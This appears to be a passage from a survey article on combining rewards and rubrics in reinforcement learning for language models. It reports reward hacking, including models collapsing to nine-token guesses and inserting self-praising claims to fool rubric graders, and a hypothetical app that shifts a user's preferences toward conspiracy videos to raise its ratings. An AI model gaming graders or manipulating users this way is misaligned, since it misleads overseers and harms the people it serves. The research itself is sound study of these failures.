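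Graders that make different mistakes affect the target differently from graders that apply different criteria. Suppose a developer asks ten graders whether each medical answer advises the user to see a doctor. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will apply that test almost perfectly, so it will reward the advice even when someone asks about a paper cut. The more the errors cancel out, the more exactly the panel enforces the standard the developer chose before training, including its flaws.

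Variety among graders can still be useful within that standard. Graders trained on different data can catch mistakes that others miss, for instance if one was trained on few questions about children. Graders that use a different method can catch other mistakes. A program that compares a drug dose with a reference table is not affected by fluent writing, though it will reject a correct dose that it fails to extract from the text. Neither kind of variety gives anyone a reason to ask whether the answer should have recommended a doctor.

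A grader with a different criterion does add something new. For example, a grader that checks whether the answer is proportionate to the problem would mark down the advice about the paper cut. The graders are then no longer estimating the same thing, so their disagreement isn't an error to average away, and the correlation formula no longer measures the panel's quality. Somebody also has to decide how much each criterion counts.

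Developers can miss this kind of disagreement if they pool the labels. Three of five programmers might call a code summary adequate, while the other two object that it leaves out a security risk. The pooled label is "adequate", so a judge that gives the same label is scored as correct, and the score doesn't reflect the objection. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, evaluations with pooled labels often make language-model judges appear to match or surpass people.

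Extra criteria can also make a reward harder to exploit. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined an ordinary preference model with a second model that scored attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They trained a policy on prompts unlike those the reward models had learned from, and judged its quality with a larger reward model. Quality rose steadily along with the combined reward, but fell under a rival method that scored only quality and length.

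When the researchers used the same combination to pick the best of many answers, it did worse than the preference model alone, because the attribute model had less training data and rated answers inaccurately. Training both parts on one shared network fixed this and gave the best results in both tests. The policy then had to satisfy more criteria, but the attributes came from an existing dataset, so people had chosen all of them before training began.

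## What training does to combined rewards

Extra criteria can make a reward harder to exploit, but a second reward can damage the objective that developers care about most, even when both rewards are accurate. Li and colleagues call this multi-reward hacking and use a small model to show how it happens.

### An easy reward beside a hard one

Suppose developers give a model one point for solving a maths problem correctly and one point for keeping the answer short. The model can make a quick guess, which is always short, or attempt a careful solution, which is usually correct. It can also do neither and earn nothing.

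Two numbers describe the situation. The first, η (eta), is the chance that an answer of either kind earns both points. The second, ρ (rho), is the chance that a careful solution is correct when it doesn't earn both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Points | Quick guess | Careful solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Only short | 1 | 90% | 0% |
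| Only correct | 1 | 0% | 81% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% | 9% |
| **Average points** | | **1.10** | **1.01** |

The careful solution is correct 91% of the time and the guess only 10%, but the guess gets more reward on average, so training selects it. The gap of 0.09 equals (1 − η)(1 − ρ), the chance that a careful solution gets no reward.

Li and colleagues proved that GRPO eventually trains any starting policy to guess every time if η and ρ are both below 1 and the combination rule meets three conditions. The rule must treat the two rewards alike, give more for one reward than for none, and never give less for both than for one. The proof uses the average update, leaving out the randomness of a real run, and doesn't limit how long this takes. In one calculation with both η and ρ below 1, the policy started with 45% careful solutions and 5% guesses. Careful solutions became more common at first,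 so an early check would not have revealed the problem. Guesses later took over, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates.

Whether this counts as hacking depends on what the developers want. If they want correctness to carry 90% of the weight and brevity 10%, the careful solution is worth 0.83 and the guess 0.19. If they value the two equally, it isn't hacking, because the reward matches what they want.

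Training with the 90–10 weights may not fix this problem, because GRPO can cancel them out. Suppose a group of eight answers to a hard problem contains no correct answers and one short one. The short answer earns 0.1 and the others earn 0. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the short answer scores about +2.6, as it would with a weight of 0.5 or 0.001. The weight can make a difference only if some answers in the group are correct.

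### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues tested this on models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They rewarded correct final answers to maths problems and, separately, any response under 200 tokens. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model on new problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
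|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum of the two | 0.220 | 9 |
| 90–10 weights | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 |
| Adjustable penalty | 0.222 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 |

With the sum, the model stopped reasoning and filled in a bare answer template. It still did better than the untrained model, because four guesses are sometimes enough, but it missed most of the improvement it would have made by training on correctness alone. The minimum led to the same behaviour for a different reason. It gives nothing to a correct solution of more than 200 tokens, so a lucky guess is an easy way to earn the reward.

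The failure of the adjustable penalty is surprising, because Girgis and colleagues found that limits shortened maths answers while keeping most of them correct. They standardised each score separately and set a minimum level for correctness, while Li and colleagues adapted the method of Moskovitz and colleagues. The details of a limit may therefore matter as much as having one.

In another test, a deliberately faulty second reward favored any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. With the sum, the model almost always gave negative answers, and pass@4 fell to 0.041. Whether a weighting is safe may depend on the model, since the 90–10 weights prevented this failure in the 4-billion-parameter model (pass@4 of 0.616) but not in a 1.7-billion-parameter one (0.040).

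The same thing happened with code. When the second reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, training on the sum of the two rewards produced fast programs that were often wrong. Pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.459 before training and 0.593 after training on correctness alone.

### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

The last row of the table uses what Li and colleagues call a gate. With "correct" and "short" each equal to 1 or 0, the version they tested is:

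reward = correct × (1 + short) / 2.

A wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a long correct one earns 0.5, and a short correct one earns 1. In the two-action example, the guess now averages 0.10 and the careful solution 0.505. Li and colleagues proved that the average GRPO update then leads to the careful solution from any starting point, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. In the experiments, the gate shortened answers by 44% on the brevity task and lowered pass@4 by about 5 percentage points. It did not lower pass@4 on the task with fast programs, where pass@4 was 0.595.

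Using the gate requires knowing which reward is the main one. Li and colleagues propose training a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and choosing the reward that changes the model least. They reason that exploiting a reward usually means producing something the untrained model almost never writes, such as a nine-token template. This test selected correctness in every setting. But a reward that gave every answer the same score would change the model even less, and they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward.

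The method also assumes a single main goal, which is reasonable for maths but less so for an assistant that has to be both helpful and harmless. If helpfulness were the main reward, a helpful but dangerous answer would get a reward of 0.5, while a harmless refusal would get 0. Li and colleagues leave multiple main goals to future work.

The experiments used artificial second rewards and models of up to 30 billion parameters. The largest model also collapsed when trained on the sum that included the faulty reward, but its behaviour with the brevity reward was unstable rather than uniformly bad. More capable models fail at fewer problems, which brings ρ closer to 1 and shrinks the advantage of guessing. They may also find shortcuts that small models miss, so it is hard to predict how the problem changes with scale.

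### Giving each reward equal influence

Other researchers treat the rewards equally but standardise each one before adding them together. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that when GRPO adds rewards before standardising them, the one with the most variable scores dominates. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. Each reward's correlation with the training signal is its own standard deviation divided by the sum's, which gives 0.20 for the first and 0.98 for the second. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group first, so both correlations become about 0.71.

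This also solves part of the calibration problem that affected soft maximin. Multiplying one reward by 10 no longer changes the result, so the units of the rewards don't affect how much each one counts. The designers still have to decide that the rewards should count equally.

One experiment trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It paraphrased the sentence in English instead, which got a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the model was trained with MO-GRPO. MO-GRPO also did best in the other four combinations of model and target language.

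*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, proposed a similar method because ordinary GRPO discards information. For example, with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO scores the answers −0.71 and +0.71 if the first earns nothing and the second earns one reward. The scores are the same if the second earns both rewards, even though it is then a better answer. Standardising each reward separately and then adding them gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case, so training reinforces the better answer more strongly.

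Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with their own method, GDPO, on tool use, maths and code, and GDPO did better on all three. On maths, with rewards for correctness and for staying within a length limit, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO. Accuracy on a high-school competition was up to 6.3% higher with GDPO than with GRPO for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and up to 2.3% higher for one with 4 billion.

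Standardising rewards, as MO-GRPO does, stops training from ignoring a reward whose scores vary little. It doesn't make a hard reward easier to earn, which is the problem Li and colleagues' method addresses. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, correctness gives them the same score, so brevity alone determines the update. MO-GRPO's gains are therefore compatible with its result in Li and colleagues' brevity test, where its pass@4 of 0.217 was no better than the plain sum's. The theorem about guessing doesn't cover MO-GRPO, and in the two-action model the method can keep the careful solution if enough answers earn both rewards. With ρ at 0.9, this requires η above about 0.18.

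*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured the remaining imbalance. Under GDPO, a reward's total influence on a batch, measured by its squared signals, is proportional to the share of groups in which it distinguishes between answers. If a format reward does so in 64% of groups and a correctness reward in 16%, format has four times the influence. The paper's correction divides each signal by the square root of its reward's share, here 0.8 and 0.4, which makes their influence equal. The correction recalculates the weights for every batch, but it can't help with a problem the model never solves.

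Liu and colleagues also found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of how the two are weighted. They recommend withholding the easy reward until the hard one reaches a threshold. Two groups using different methods and tasks thus arrived at essentially the same gate, and both versions require people to rank the objectives first.

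Some designs make larger changes to how rewards are combined. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the combination during training based on which rewards lag behind, how much they fluctuate and whether they have recently improved. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) proposes combining policies instead of rewards, partly because conflicting preferences interfere with each other when training adds them together.

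### How one objective falls while the total rises

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a rule for this kind of interference. For a small training step:

change in an objective ≈ step size × covariance of that objective with the total score.

The covariance is positive if answers with higher totals also tend to score higher on the objective, and negative if they tend to score lower. For example, suppose that half of a model's answers are careful, with 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity, and half are terse, with 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 1.0 and 1.2. The terse answers have the higher total but the lower accuracy, so the covariance is negative:

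0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) × (1.0 − 1.2) = −0.025.

A step of size 0.1 therefore lowers average accuracy by about 0.0025 while raising the total. The covariance depends on the policy's current answers, so its sign can change during training. As a result, fixed weights can improve an objective at first and harm it later.

Lu and Jiang trained small models for accuracy, clarity and conciseness on maths problems. They compared nine established ways of combining objectives and one of their own. In 19 of 30 runs, one objective fell well below its peak while another improved, and the one that fell was always accuracy. Training on accuracy alone gave one of the models a final accuracy of 0.535, while an ordinary weighted sum of all three objectives gave 0.359. Some of that gap reflects the general instability of reinforcement learning, since accuracy also fell from its peak when it was the only objective,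 though by 0.059, compared with 0.141 when all three were combined. Even with three objectives, the model ended up far more accurate than it was before training, but it improved less than it did when trained on accuracy alone.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Of the 19 runs with interference, 18 used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum caused interference, and eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. Li and colleagues saw severe collapses in a model of the same family and size, but they used a different brevity reward. Lu and Jiang's models began with a perfect conciseness score, so shorter outputs could not raise it.

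Interference also appeared outside maths. When a model learned to summarise articles, its summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the source, because summaries with so little content contain few errors. But their coverage of the articles fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

The covariance rule explains only some of these declines. In an instruction-following test, helpfulness fell slightly, and its covariance with the total was negative on 42% of prompts. But the covariance was almost never negative in the maths and summary experiments, where the larger drops occurred. The rule describes a single small step, while a training run takes hundreds of larger ones.

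Lu and Jiang's own method raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, it raised final accuracy in maths from 0.358 to 0.435, though accuracy ended up with 74% of the weight and the answers became less concise. It didn't prevent the collapse in summaries. The weights change throughout training, but people choose the covariance target beforehand.

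### When a better grader is not enough

Rubrics combine many more scores than these experiments did, and a language model has to judge each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI distinguished grading mistakes from flaws in the rubric.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with rewards from either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both graders against a panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which never supplied rewards. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, and the strong grader on 92% in both.

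Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three panel judges. With the weak grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the policy's new credit was for things the panel didn't find in the answers. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative, because a criterion didn't count as rejected if even one judge credited it. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise with the weak grader in medicine.

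Common mistakes included crediting answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion and claims that an answer only implied. A better grader makes fewer of these mistakes, so Mahmoud and colleagues next tested whether good grading was enough.

The panel compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with those from the original model. When the judges saw the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The judges and the two models were the same in both comparisons, so careless grading can't easily explain the reversal. The rubric must have omitted or underweighted something the judges otherwise cared about.

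On a seven-point scale, their ratings of the model rose after training by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something. It is easier to list what a good answer includes than every way an answer could mislead.

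The strong grader still helped. In medicine, the drop in overall quality was less than half as large as with the weak grader. But the researchers trained each version only once, and the panel's members may share blind spots. Language models also made the judgments without a rubric, so those judgments don't directly measure what doctors or patients would prefer.

A grader can credit an answer for praising itself. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on science rubrics increasingly wrote claims such as "The response meets the rubric criteria" instead of supplying the required content. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Before reinforcement learning, this model had learned to imitate answers that a teacher model wrote with the rubric in view. A second model had instead practised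 on its own answers while a teacher with access to the rubric guided its choice of each next word. It made few such claims, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Both models were trained on the same kind of rubric reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which exploits a model learns.

### Easy points that make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation for the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found. It argues that much of the reversal comes from adding up the scores for each criterion, because easy points can make up for a missed decision.

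Suppose a rubric for chest pain has six criteria of equal weight. Three require emergency advice: call an ambulance, don't drive, and unlock the front door. The other three require the answer to mention risk factors, suggest a follow-up appointment, and recommend exercise after recovery. An answer that leaves out only the ambulance scores 5 out of 6, or 0.83, although it misses the most important advice.

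The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. The chest pain answer would then lose all the credit for the emergency group and score 0.5. Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. Meeting the third emergency criterion earns the group's full credit if the answer already meets the other two, but only a quarter of the time if the answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of them.

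The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics and scored its answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measured how much of a detailed rubric an answer satisfied. Appropriateness measured whether the answer made the right decision and stated it clearly, using separate criteria written by physicians. Training on a sum of criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

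The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward about as much as that deletion did.

They then trained the model with different ways of combining the criteria:

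| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the combination rule caused part of the damage. Cutting the length of the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone did not explain the loss. The single overall score also did well, which fits the earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues that overall ratings worked somewhat better than sums.

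But every version trained on rubric rewards remained far below the untrained model, so missing criteria could also be a cause. Under the "failure clauses" in the last row, a group earns no credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. These clauses in effect add criteria about what to avoid, as Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation would suggest, and removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. A high score in one group can still offset a low score in another, because the final reward adds them up.

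The size of the problem depends heavily on the task. In one comparison, training on a sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points on medical questions, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little, but the model improved more when the researchers also rewrote them. Training on an ordinary rubric sum was still useful overall. Across seven benchmarks in these four areas, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 39.2 before training, 45.6 after training on sums and 46.9 with the rewritten groups.

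### Separate principles against one overall preference

Separate objectives also did better in an early comparison. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of answers on 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy. For the method, called MORLAIF, Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle and combined their scores into one reward. The baseline used a single preference model, trained on comparisons based on more general principles from *Constitutional AI*.

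Crowdworkers preferred the MORLAIF version of Llama-2-7B by a large margin. Separate preference models built on GPT-2-medium predicted human choices slightly better than a single preference model built on Llama-2-7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters. This suggests that narrow questions are easier to learn than overall quality. But all of these models are now old, and MORLAIF's advantage, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, shrank as the models got larger.

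Williams also compared seven combination rules, including a weighted sum, the minimum and the median, and found no difference between them beyond noise. But in the experiments by Li and colleagues, the rule determined whether the model reasoned at all. This may be because Li and colleagues used only two rewards, and a nine-token answer earned full marks on one of them. A similar trick in Williams's experiments would have had to do well on many of the 12 principles.

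Williams acknowledges that a weighted sum of the principles is equivalent to a single reward in theory. But when Williams chose weights for the separate scores to match a set of human preferences, only sycophancy received a negative weight, which indicated that people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. A single preference model trained on those choices could learn the same bias without anyone noticing. With separate models, developers can set sycophancy's weight to zero, or make it positive to discourage flattery, without collecting the feedback again.

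## Whether changing the graders during training frees the target

Developers who keep scores separate can change each score's weight during training. Newer methods change the criteria themselves or retrain the grader. Developers hope that a policy will have less chance to exploit a changing target, but every method leaves part of the target fixed.

### Moving the weights

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models on maths problems, with yes-or-no rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Models quickly learn to be concise, so a fixed weight on conciseness wastes effort on something they can already do.

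Their main method starts with equal weights. At each step, it calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to raise each objective. An objective's influence is high if that change is large and would also help the other objectives. The method then updates the weights:

new weight = old weight × e<sup>k × influence</sup>, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

Here k sets how fast the weights change. If k × influence is 0.3 for accuracy, 0.1 for clarity and −0.2 for conciseness, three weights that start equal become 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25.

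For a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters trained with GRPO, the best trade-offs found with weights that moved during training averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per answer, compared with 83.0% and 861 tokens for fixed equal weights. The weight on conciseness settled at about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost shifted to accuracy. Under another training algorithm, moving weights produced the shortest and clearest answers, but one set of fixed weights produced slightly more accurate ones.

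A second method keeps the weights people supply but multiplies the whole reward by up to 2 when the model extends its Pareto frontier. With GRPO, it beat fixed weights on all three objectives in only one of three settings. That isn't surprising, because GRPO normally cancels out a multiplier that applies to every answer.

The three objectives, the checks that score them and the formula for the weights all stay fixed. The formula gives more weight to objectives the model can still improve, which are not necessarily the ones people value most. Even if users cared mainly about short answers, the formula could reduce the weight on brevity.

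### Dropping criteria at random

When a rubric never changes, the policy has time to find the rubric's gaps. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric as written but ignores part of it at each step. For each prompt, it randomly removes about 30% or 50% of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and scores all 16 answers on the same remaining criteria. It makes a new selection at the next step. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized" gets no credit for the summary when that criterion is removed.

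Every 20 steps, two judges scored the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. GPT-4o mini also supplied the training rewards, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Without dropout, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter model in medicine peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising. The table gives Claude's scores, in per cent, with the late score averaged over steps 400 to 600:

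| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made little difference to the peak score but slowed the decline after it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Developers who could afford to run the better judge regularly might get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak.

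Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all require a clear structure and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. A version that drops similar criteria together did better in both subjects at every model size.

On average, however, dropout does not move the target. Suppose one answer leads its group because of a single criterion worth 3 points, and another leads because of three criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 1.5 points, but the first varies more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 compared with about 0.9. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO standardises the scores, the average signal is the full rubric's signal multiplied by the share of criteria kept. They suggest, as an intuition, that the extra noise slows the learning of narrow tricks.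 Dropout also cannot add criteria that the full rubric lacks, such as a check for drug interactions in a medical rubric.

### Writing new criteria during training

Other methods can add what a rubric left out. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks, although one adds an unnecessary detail and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the paper treats as a strength.

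At each training step, the current model writes eight answers to a prompt, and an earlier version writes eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini compares them in pairs and writes new weighted criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover. After removing duplicates, the procedure adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones. A grader scores the current model's answers on the combined list, and GRPO updates the model. The search for new criteria starts over each time the prompt comes up.

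A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a 46.4% win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, after training on human-written criteria, and 55.0% with the additions. On Arena-Hard, a harder test, its win rate rose from 52.4% to 56.5%. On held-out prompts with only human-written criteria, its score rose from 61.0 to 63.2. But adjusted for answer length, the AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the unadjusted gain. Adding the same general criteria to every prompt gave an unadjusted win rate of 44.4%, which suggests that tailoring criteria to the answers did help.

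New criteria can also be wrong. Sulphur dioxide turns limewater milky too, so rewarding the claim that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide would teach the model an error. o3-mini is also instructed to base every criterion on one of the answers, so it is unlikely to add a criterion for a safety warning that all the answers omit.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the method by assuming that a true set of weighted criteria exists and that the rubric contains only some of them. They prove that the error in the training signal is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. On this account, the rubric moves closer to a true target that stays fixed.

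*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing criteria to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and a language model writes criteria that stay in use throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the model's answers and search results and proposes more criteria. Some reward useful new findings, while others penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score. GPT-4.1 mini scores the answers. The system then deletes any added criterion that gives every answer the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most, up to a limit.

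The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it, slightly above the 64.9 that OpenAI's Deep Research scored at the time. The gain reflects the entire reinforcement learning stage, so it doesn't show how much the changing criteria contributed.

Keeping the criteria with the widest spread can remove ones that would be useful later. A yes-or-no criterion's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 if two of four answers meet it, but 0 if all four or none do, in which case the system deletes it. GRPO could learn nothing from that criterion at that step, but without it the system can't catch the same fault if it appears later. Yang and colleagues also found that giving more weight to the criteria that best separated answers led to a late score of 27.0% in medicine, compared with 28.2% with no intervention. They suspect that the policy is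 learning to game these criteria. The penalties for bad habits in Shao and colleagues' design may counteract this.

*RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between answers but keeps their number and maximum scores constant, so the reward always runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 late in training may reflect harder criteria than the same score earlier. To see whether the model has improved, developers need a separate test that doesn't change.

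A rubric can also change before training instead of during it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent looks for a bad answer that meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A judge confirms the fault, and another agent repairs the rubric. After at most seven rounds, training starts with the finished rubric. Models trained this way did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, so a target that stays fixed for the entire run can still provide some of the benefit of revising criteria.

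### Retraining the grader alongside the policy

In the methods above, the models that write and apply the criteria do not learn. *ARCO* (2026) trains an agent on multi-step tasks alongside an evaluator that writes rubrics and scores each step. Both learn from the same attempts. The evaluator's scores for the steps must add up to the observed outcome. If success counts as 1, for example, four steps might get 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. When the agent starts failing in a new way, the evaluator has to adjust its scores to match the outcome. A penalty also keeps its rubrics close to those of a frozen copy, because otherwise it might write meaningless rubrics while its scores still added up correctly.

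*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a system that chooses whether each group of answers trains the policy or the rubric writer. If the rewards separate the answers, the group trains the policy. If the answers differ but the rubric doesn't separate them, the system saves the group to train the rubric writer. If the answers are all alike, the policy doesn't train on them. The paper reports more specific criteria and fewer groups from which the policy had nothing to learn.

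*EvoRubrics* (2026) goes furthest, training the rubric writer and the policy against each other at every step without outside supervision. This makes the target less fixed, but it also leaves less to keep the target tied to what people want. If the rubric writer is rewarded mainly for telling answers apart, it could learn to do so using differences nobody cares about.

| What changes | Example | What stays fixed |
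|---|---|---|
| Weights | Lu and colleagues | Objectives, checks and update formula |
| Criteria in force | Yang and colleagues | Full rubric, grader and share dropped |
| Criteria | Rezaei and colleagues | Human-written criteria, the model that writes additions and its instructions |
| Criteria | Shao and colleagues | Initial criteria, the writing and judging models, and the rule for keeping criteria |
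| Grader | *ARCO* | Measure of success, frozen copy and training rule |

### Three levels of updating

Spizzirri distinguishes three levels of updating. At the first, developers replace the target on a schedule, for instance by retraining a reward model every month. Between replacements, the system still optimises a fixed target, so Spizzirri calls the new version "a fresher dead snapshot". At the second level, the system's parameters keep changing while people use it, but its objective stays fixed.

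At the third level, the system's dealings with people help form its values and can change the concepts it uses to understand them. In the earlier case, users consent to more because they have grown attached to their assistant. Updating at the first level would add their recent approvals to the data. At the second, the assistant would get better at obtaining approval. At the third, it could recognise that approval given out of attachment may not be real consent. Spizzirri counts only the third level as an escape from a fixed target, because the first two still give the system a fixed measure to optimise even after that measure has stopped meaning what people intended.

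Spizzirri tries to make the distinction testable by listing four things that can be closed to revision: the system's parameters, its objective, human oversight and its concepts. Spizzirri counts a system as closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, and as open only if it can revise both.

Online rubrics are hard to classify by this test. The criteria change in response to the policy's answers, so the objective seems open, but o3-mini's own concepts don't change, so the system would be neither closed nor open. One could also call the system closed by treating o3-mini, its instructions and the rule for adding criteria as one large fixed objective, much as a formula for dividing a robot's time determined every later change in its rewards. One could treat the revision rule of a third-level system the same way, so the test requires deciding which parts of the system belong to the objective.

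A more practical test is whether training can start penalising something it used to reward without a developer editing the code or the instructions. Shao and colleagues' system can do this when GPT-4.1 detects that the model being trained is copying its sources. But GPT-4.1 had already learned that copying was bad. To test for a new concept, researchers would have to show that no model in the system had learned it, which would be difficult for models trained on much of the internet.

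It is also hard to tell a good revision from drift. Spizzirri wants an open system to keep its commitments in new situations, revise its concepts when new moral problems arise, and resist manipulation. Researchers could test a system by giving it a good argument for a change that would lower its reward and a bad argument for one that would raise it. If only the bad argument persuaded the system, it would seem to be following its reward. But somebody would have to decide which argument was good, using a standard that the system couldn't rewrite during the test. Spizzirri acknowledges having no criteria yet for telling real responsiveness to moral reasons from a convincing simulation. The third level is therefore precise enough to rule out some designs, but not to specify how to build one.

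Spizzirri argues that the risks of an open system are manageable because people can watch its values develop and intervene, as they do with children. But psychologists can recognise healthy development in children because they have studied many who grew up, and there is no such record for AI systems that revise their own values.

### Earning more by changing the judge

A target that responds to a system can also be influenced by it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. In a version with invented scores, an app gets 2 points a day for showing him ordinary videos. For conspiracy videos, it gets −10 on the first day and 6 a day after that, because Bob now believes them. Bob as he was at the start would have given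 them −10 every day.

| Days | Ordinary videos | Conspiracy videos, scored by Bob at the time | Conspiracy videos, scored by the original Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −10 | −10 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | −40 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | −50 |
| 30 | 60 | 164 | −300 |

From the fifth day on, an app that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them does better by turning him into a believer. This can happen even if the ratings are accurate, because by then he sincerely likes the videos. Updating the reward model with his latest ratings wouldn't help, since they would reflect his new taste.

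Planning only a day ahead would protect Bob, but it wouldn't protect people from clickbait, which earns reward immediately and does its damage later. Carroll and colleagues also consider simple cases in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the average reward after it is higher than any policy could earn without it.

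Keeping Bob's original preferences as the target can also cause problems, though it seems safer. If he already believed the theories when developers recorded his preferences, the system would have a reason to stop him from changing his mind. A system with a fixed target can even lead someone to lose the preferences on which the target was based. Derek, another of the paper's examples, longs to be a poet, so an assistant serving that wish encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.
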